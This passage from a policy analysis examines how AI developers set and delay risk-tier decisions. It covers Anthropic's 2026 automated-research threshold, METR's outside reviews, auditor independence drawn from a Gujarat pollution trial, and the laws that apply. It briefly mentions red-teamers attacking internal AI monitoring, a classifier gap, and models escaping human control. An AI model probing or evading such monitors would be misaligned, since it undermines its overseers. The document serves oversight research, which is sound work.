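| Microsoft | How much dangerous help a model counts as giving | Help that existing tools, including freely downloadable models, already give does not count |
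| Amazon | Probably the same as Microsoft | Help that public research or existing tools already give does not count |

The clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI relax the safeguards without changing the tier, while Meta's definition can prevent a tier increase. Read literally, it means that the second company to build a model with some catastrophic ability would never have to classify that model as critical, because the threat would exist without it. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

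In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to "rigorously confirm" that the risk had changed before relaxing its safeguards. That would be difficult, because OpenAI would need to know that the rival's model had crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that relaxing its own would not add meaningfully to the danger. Developers struggle to establish whether even their own models have crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, and rivals keep many of their safeguards secret. Competitive pressure may also lead a company to overrate its own protections and underrate those of its rivals.

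Even an accurate comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that a terrorist may not know which model is the least protected, may find it hard to use, or may get further by combining two models. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, so the risk from the first doesn't justify adding the second. Small increases in risk also compound. If companies relax their safeguards ten times and each change raises the total risk by 5%, the risk ends up about 1.63 times as high (1.05¹⁰).

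OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on how protective the rival is. If one developer has almost no safeguards, every other company with such a clause could reduce its own to just above that level.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's policy used to begin with strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals did not have similar ones. Version 3.0 begins with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the stronger safeguards and now leaves Anthropic with no obligation to adopt them.

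## A case followed closely: Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that automates research. This is the only tier decision whose timing an outsider with internal access has publicly assessed. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, 118 days earlier, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic may therefore have acted promptly or about four months late.

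### Twice the old pace

The threshold can be crossed in two ways. The first is for a model to replace Anthropic's whole research staff, and Anthropic did not think that even Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model in November, was close to doing so. The disagreement was about the second, an observed or expected doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research.

In Anthropic's arithmetic, an ordinary year multiplies the effective scale of AI development by 9, and a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81. By the same arithmetic, a year at 1.5 times the old pace multiplies it by 27, and a year at 1.97 times the old pace multiplies it by 9^1.97, or about 76. A company at 1.97 is therefore in almost the same position as one at 2, but only the company at 2 has crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within a few percent, so a company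 this close to the threshold has to decide how to handle its uncertainty.

### Sixteen employees

In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold it then had. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because its models already did so well on most of its tests of independent work that the results were no longer very informative. Anthropic asked the staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 did not choose the most reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

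METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised this in May. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the claim about all 16 was inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. Even the most reassuring answer on offer covered any chance below 50%, so an employee who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would have chosen it. In the worked example, society wanted action at 2% and the conflicted developer acted at 50%. A survey like this one could not have distinguished 2% from a figure just below 50%.

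The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers suggested more risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though METR had only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the worrying answers biases the result even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose one worried employee and one unworried employee both misread the question and tick the wrong box. The follow-up corrects only the unworried employee's mistake, so the final count of worried employees is too low.

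METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but largely because of evidence from outside the report. This included its own tests and the lack of credible accounts of the model automating a field of research in the months since its release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

The METR criticism that mattered most later was that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. If AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress might still become much faster. METR recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in the efficiency of its algorithms. By then Anthropic had removed the lower threshold, and the pace of progress had become the main question.

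### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic tracks the pace of capability gains with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The index was already rising faster when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that assessment, Anthropic accepted that the acceleration was real but attributed it to advances by human researchers. The notes add that a model's score reflects the research that went into it, so the model's own contribution to research shows up only in the scores of its successors.

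Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering models up to 15 July. Anthropic wrote that leading indicators, which should move before the index, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought its models had since been a key factor in keeping progress fast. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic kept the overall risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic also acknowledged being less confident that it was below the threshold.

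Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic did not plan to release a stronger internal model called Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's risk report but had not.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

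"Less than a factor of 2" could describe an acceleration of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed what it called an "early warning threshold".

### METR's estimate for October

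On 5 November, METR published this review and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. METR warned in the assessment that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public case rests heavily on the index.

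Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered a lot when the speed-up began in late 2025.

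Estimates from around this time differ a good deal, partly because they measure different things. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is the source for the two estimates from Anthropic's system cards.

| Pace compared with the past | Basis | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's public account of its leading indicators | August |
| At least 1.5 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Late September |
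| About 1.7 | System card for a Claude Haiku model | By early November |
| 1.97 | One leading indicator in the private August report, calculated by METR | November |
| 1.9 | Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | November |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate when it included other developers' models | November |
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement for October | November |

The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. If that uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

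The trend may instead be a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that this pattern fitted the data quite well. METR had argued only against a jump with no lasting acceleration.

In a short post, the blogger nostalgebraist doubted that AI assistance caused Anthropic's doubled rate of progress at all. OpenAI's models had also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and may also have come from this kind of training. If so, the pace doubled without AI doing much of the research, and what Anthropic observed would not count as crossing the threshold. METR's reasons for crediting AI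 with most of the current acceleration are redacted, so outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

### Had Anthropic crossed it by October?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

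Cotra also explained why doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from better algorithms and from computing power for training, which has not been growing faster. Algorithms would therefore have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving them takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find.

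In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their work about 12-fold on average. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but it is weak evidence because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

Cotra compared the current pace only with the past, whereas Anthropic's policy also requires it to be double what the company would expect today without significant help from AI. Suppose progress is now at 2 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, and

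2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67

which is short of a doubling. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, who forecast AI progress, likewise derived an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 from METR's figures. If the pace were 3 times the old one, at the top of the range METR considered unsurprising, the same calculation would give 3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.14, and Anthropic would be over. On METR's central estimates, then, Anthropic had probably not yet observed the doubling that its policy describes, even in October. It could still cross the threshold by expecting one.

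### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and it revised what it told investors about the acceleration twice in 15 days. Zinner compared the three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. The amended prospectus also stated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

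On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic removed the sentence about current models and announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

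A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the later statement was about where the company's research is heading. But the tier increase was unusual because Anthropic had met a threshold for dangerous capabilities without identifying any existing model that crossed it.

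### What changed afterwards

The immediate consequences were modest. Two days later, Zinner reported finding no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow.

The policy's provisions on monitoring and security research for this threshold now apply. Anthropic also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the combined participants in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Some of the security research was already under way, so it is hard to say how much of this work the determination caused.

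The policy did not require the pause in releases or the delay in training that news outlets reported at the end of November. Amodei had already called in September for the industry to slow down, so Anthropic might have taken both steps even without the determination.

Anthropic has also begun to publish figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These figures are closer to the early evidence METR had asked for in May, because a company can measure how much of the work AI does before the resulting model exists.

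### Slow measures, a vague threshold or reluctance

The simplest explanation for a late determination is that acceleration takes time to show up in test scores. In dprkay's version of METR's chart, Anthropic's index was rising by 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year, and the faster trend pulls ahead of the old one by 14 points a year. If a model's score were uncertain by 2 points either way (an invented figure), the model would have to be about 4 points above the old trend to stand out clearly, which would take about three and a half months. The research behind the model would have happened even earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges later in its title that the measurements are not getting easier.

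This delay probably explains why Anthropic missed an earlier acceleration, but it doesn't explain the August report very well, because Anthropic already had a leading indicator close to 2. The policy also allowed it to act on what it expected. If AI was helping to speed up research and was still improving, an estimate just below 2 in July suggested that the company would soon be above 2. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning in November and could have considered it in August. But it thought the July estimate was probably too high, and the figure of about 1.7 in the later system card gives that view some support.

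The vagueness of the threshold explains more, because Anthropic has to choose a measure of progress, estimate what would have happened without AI, and decide how much of the difference AI caused. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote after METR's assessment that AI was speeding up research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Even with the private data, most researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, so it is hard to accuse Anthropic of ignoring an obvious result.

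A company with a vague threshold must still decide what to do when it is unsure whether a model meets it. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not show that the model was far enough below the weapons threshold. In August 2026, it thought it might have exceeded a factor of 2 but treated the research threshold as not met. Under a rule like the one for Opus 4, Anthropic would probably have made a precautionary designation in August, because saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this" comes close to admitting that it could not rule it out.

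The wording of the August report is the best evidence of reluctance. Anthropic told METR that it might have passed a factor of 2, but told the public that it had not. The public statement was defensible as a central estimate, but it omitted the uncertainty that mattered most to readers who wanted to know how close the company was to the threshold. The wording and follow-up of the February survey also favoured a rule-out.

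Anthropic had less reason to delay the determination itself. It had dropped its commitment to pause, and some of the required work was under way, so crossing the threshold imposed a fairly small burden. Announcing in August that AI progress had doubled might still have been awkward while Anthropic continued development at roughly full speed. A wish for publicity could have been a reason to announce sooner, because investors might welcome faster research and the announcement would have supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Anthropic passed up that publicity in August, which suggests that publicity wasn't its main motive.

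Securities law is a more likely reason for the timing. An American company that sells shares is liable to investors if its prospectus misstates or omits important facts, even if the mistake is innocent. Courts have also let investors sue companies that described a risk as something that might happen when it already had. That would be a good reason for Anthropic to replace "may not identify" with an admission that it had failed to do so before. It could also have been risky to keep the sentence about current models without mentioning what Anthropic expected from the next ones. Preparing to list seems to have made Anthropic more forthcoming, whereas Moody's ratings became more generous after it listed its shares.

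METR's publication is an alternative explanation, since Anthropic knew that outsiders were about to question its August statement. Anthropic's warning that it might "imminently meet" the threshold came three days before METR published, but after METR had finished its work at the company. Anthropic may also have received new internal results in those weeks. The public record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

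Anthropic's description of its position in August is stronger evidence of reluctance than the timing of its determination. If the determination was late, the delay probably did little harm, since METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The same delay would matter more at a faster pace. In 118 days, the effective scale of AI development roughly doubles at the old rate and quadruples at twice that rate, so a company that takes four months to recognise that the rate has really doubled will be deciding about considerably stronger models than the ones it measured.

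## What outside reviewers can and cannot check

Anthropic let METR read both the private and public versions of the August report, which is how METR found that Anthropic had been less certain in private. So reviewers with inside access can find problems that the public cannot. How far to trust these reviewers depends on who chooses them, who pays them and who controls what they publish. The best evidence on this is a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India.

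### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire an auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. An auditor can work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and can lose its certificate for false reports. These safeguards achieved little. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so auditors were probably skipping some. The regulator did not trust the reports and gave them only a cursory look.

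Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. They applied new rules to a randomly chosen half:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
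- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 that other factories paid on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit 29% of the time, often with a figure just below the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

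The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions.

Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, though they found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes support each other. Without re-checks, a factory can still bribe an auditor it did not choose, and if factories choose their auditors, those known for leniency get more work even with re-checks.

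Reviewers of AI models are unlikely to be as dishonest as Gujarat's auditors, some of whom seem to have reported measurements they never took. But their job is harder, because no instrument measures whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The trial is still relevant because the old system in Gujarat failed despite having outside auditors, professional qualifications and penalties for cheating.

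### The terms of METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit, has published more outside reviews of AI developers' risk assessments than any other reviewer covered here. The table shows the terms of six reviews it published in 2026. The last column counts time from the company report under review, except where it gives another starting point.

| METR's review | Chosen by | Paid for by | What METR saw | Company's control over publication | How long afterwards |
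|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | METR | Unredacted report and other material | Withheld five passages of its own report | About 4 weeks |
| 8 May, automated research (February report) | Anthropic | METR | The report and some non-public evidence | Kept much of the evidence private | A little over 10 weeks |
| May, AI agents inside four companies | METR and the companies | METR | Best internal models and company data | Could redact or withdraw silently, but not veto | About 2 months after the period assessed |
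| 20 October, misaligned models (August report) | Anthropic | METR | Internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact; did neither | About 10 weeks |
| 5 November, automated research (August report) | Anthropic | METR | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | About 12 weeks |
| 5 November, pace of research in October | Anthropic | METR | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redacted most of the most informative evidence | 5 days before Anthropic declared the threshold met |

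METR does not charge the companies it reviews. METR's *Updates* record that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, and Bot Mutiny reported that most of the free use Anthropic supplied for the October assessment was for data analysis.

A reviewer that takes no fee can still depend on the company it reviews. In its four-company review, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies and that this affected its judgement about which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also let any of them leave the pilot without a public announcement. A developer unhappy with METR can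 refuse to work with it again, much as a Gujarat factory could hire a different auditor.

The terms have improved in some respects. The four companies had no right to approve that report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements required approval. But Anthropic could have blocked the October review of its chapter on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this veto in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and said that Anthropic's comments had not changed any of their conclusions. They described the review as relatively lightweight because they had seen only the internal report.

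For the two November publications, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR itself lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

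Some useful checks need only modest access. For example, METR noticed the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey. It published two versions of its May review, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what changed. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes clear that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence private. METR's March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did more on this point by covering the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public.

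Safeguards are easier to check than risk tiers, because an attack on them either works or fails. METR sent a staff member to attack Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks, and later did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises found new weaknesses. But reviewers can only find flaws in what they examine. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not weapons.

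The reviews also lag behind development. By the time METR has reviewed a determination, the developer may be using a much stronger model. The assessment of October's research pace came out sooner because METR was already working inside the company, which suggests that standing access would shorten the wait.

No second team routinely re-checks METR's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Random re-checks would also be less effective for AI, because developers make so few determinations. Suppose that outsiders re-check a fifth of all reports and always recognise a false one. The chance that they catch an auditor who files ten false reports is

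1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%,

but for a developer that makes three false rule-outs it is only 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. Reviewers would probably need to check every important determination.

### When Anthropic must have an outside review

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has heavily redacted the Risk Report that covers it. The redaction condition makes sense, because the public can examine an unredacted report for itself. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which makes that condition a problem.

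Outside review is most useful when a developer has wrongly concluded that a model is below a threshold, but that conclusion also makes the review optional. In the August report, Anthropic treated its July models as below the threshold. On that view it had no duty to seek a review, but if METR was right that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, the duty may already have applied. METR did review the chapter, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. A developer that determines four months late that a model has crossed the threshold also delays compulsory review by four months, and one that never does so can avoid compulsory review altogether.

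The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review whether or not the threshold has been met, but it did not request one in August. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, so compulsory review could first apply to its next Risk Report, due by about mid-February 2027 under the policy's schedule.

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI also decides whether to involve outside testers. It promises to do so if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

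Anthropic has since arranged an outside review that covers more than the one its policy requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions but can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic could presumably end this arrangement more easily than it could drop a requirement in its policy.

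Anthropic also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It said evaluators should be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company they assess.

Accenture's independence is open to question. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also uses Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, more than any other customer. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture over those five years, it would make up only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, which is about $70 billion a year. This is close to Enron's share of Moody's revenue, which was too small to explain much. But Accenture may hope for more business from Anthropic, and Herpfer and Maturana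 found that rating agencies favoured clients who were likely to bring them more business.

Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but said that neither existed yet. Gujarat's central fund was a small version of pooled funding. There are also no standards for what evaluators inside a company may see or must report.

### How much assurance a review can give

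Readers need some way to tell a light review from a thorough one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly describe only a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for all developers of leading models. AAL-2 involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and they recommended it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

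METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn had some features of AAL-2, since it used internal data and interviews to study the company as a whole. The October review of the chapter on misaligned models was closer to AAL-1, because METR relied on a single document that Anthropic had written.

It is harder to check whether a company raised a model's tier late than to check what the model can do, because lateness depends on what people at the company knew and when. The last column of this table is inferred from the published descriptions of the levels.

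| Claim | What the reviewer would need | Lowest level likely to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is over the threshold today | The model and adequate tests | AAL-1 |
| The public report matches the private one | Both versions | AAL-1 |
| Staff had already concluded that the model was over | Dated drafts, messages or interviews | AAL-2 |
| Nobody had reached that conclusion earlier | Complete records, with deception ruled out | AAL-4 |

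Outside reviewers can sometimes catch a late tier increase, since a single dated memo could prove that a company delayed. But at the levels of assurance available today, they cannot certify that an increase was prompt, because they cannot be confident that nobody hid such a memo. They also need to ask for the right records. Diaz's testimony about Enron was useful because it gave the day Moody's had first decided on a junk rating. An AI reviewer would similarly want to know what the safety team first recommended, and when.

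Even with better access, outside reviewers cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold that nobody knows how to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could show to be true or false, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence to be public, because shared standards cannot develop from private judgements. This is a fair criticism of METR's November assessment, but METR could not have resolved it alone, because Anthropic feared that publishing the redacted evidence would help other developers speed up.

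Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. A rule-out could then lapse when the developer trains a stronger model or gives the existing one better tools.

### What laws and agreements require

Governments have begun to ask for outside checks, but most of the rules let the developer choose who does them.

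| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check | Who chooses the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; regulators have been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026 | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Developer, though regulators can appoint their own experts |
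| US pre-release access | Voluntary framework ordered in June 2026 | Government access up to 30 days before release | Government |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed on 29 September 2026 | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Developer |

SB 53 mainly covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must report how much outsiders were involved in assessing it. A company that used no outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

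Other parts of SB 53 may do more to discourage late tier increases. Companies must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer could probably defend a wide range of conclusions under a threshold as vague as Anthropic's for automated research. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company. Their reports could reveal the kind of dated internal evidence that outside reviewers may never see. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

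New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office could gradually learn to recognise doubtful tier determinations, much as bank supervisors learned to compare risk models. But neither state requires an independent check of the tier a developer assigns. Both laws also use computing power to define which models they cover, so a developer that learns to train more efficiently could build a dangerous model that neither law covers.

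The EU's Code of Practice goes further and requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that could cause large-scale harm. They may skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

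The Code also requires signatories to estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and to justify the estimate. These estimates come close to the evidence needed to tell good planning from stalling. If a developer forecast in January that its model would cross a threshold in June, then declared the threshold crossed in December, a regulator could ask what had changed. The estimates go to the EU's AI Office, and developers need not publish them in full, so the public may never be able to compare the forecasts with the declarations.

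Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Of these powers, appointing experts most resembles the assignment of auditors in Gujarat, but it depends on the Commission deciding to investigate, whereas Gujarat's auditors visited every factory.

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Government testers don't depend on a developer for fees or future work. But in early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework. A check kept private can still influence a developer, but outsiders cannot use it to judge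 whether a tier is right.

The government has also gone beyond testing. On 12 June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and it later asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. If officials can block a release because of test results, developers have more to lose from alarming ones and may be less willing to share their own doubts about a model.

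The next deadline falls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know which standards the auditors will apply.

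## Rules that could make a tier change believable

Outsiders have little reason to believe a developer that says its own model is below a threshold, because the developer gains by raising the tier late. In the invented example of a developer with a conflict of interest, society wanted the tier raised once the chance that the model was over the threshold passed 2%. The developer waited until it reached 50%, which took 7.8 months. Eight changes to the rules could shorten that wait. Rating agencies, supervisors or AI developers have tried parts of most of them, but nobody has run a controlled test of any on tier decisions.

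### Raise the tier by default

A model normally stays in the lower tier until its developer determines that it has crossed a threshold, so inconclusive evidence favours the developer. The rule could instead require the developer to prove by a fixed date that the model has not crossed the threshold, with the tier rising automatically if the developer failed to do so.

Suppose the developer in the example must show every three months that the probability is below 5%. It can do so at the start, when the probability is 2%. Three months later the probability is about 8%, so the tier rises almost five months before the developer would have chosen to raise it.

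Anthropic's policy had such a rule when the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. The rule was vague about how far below the threshold a model had to be. When Anthropic introduced the rule in 2024, the company dropped an earlier requirement for a sixfold safety buffer and conceded that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to determine how wide the gap should be.

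The date must also be one the developer cannot postpone. Anthropic now gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model that is much riskier than its earlier ones, but the 30 days begin only when it determines that the model is much riskier. A company therefore cannot miss this deadline by being slow to decide. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends assigning tiers at defined points in a system's life, starting before the main training run. The start of training or the first internal use would be harder to postpone than the date of the company's own determination.

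As tests get easier for models to pass, developers may be unable to rule anything out. Under a default increase, every new model would then end up in the top tier, and outsiders would learn very little from the tier. But a default increase would also give developers a reason to improve their tests. At present a developer can benefit from inconclusive tests, whereas under a default increase it would have to invest in better ones to keep a harmless model in the lower tier.

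### Put the model on watch

Watch lists and negative outlooks let a rating agency warn investors early when it is still worried about having to reverse a downgrade.

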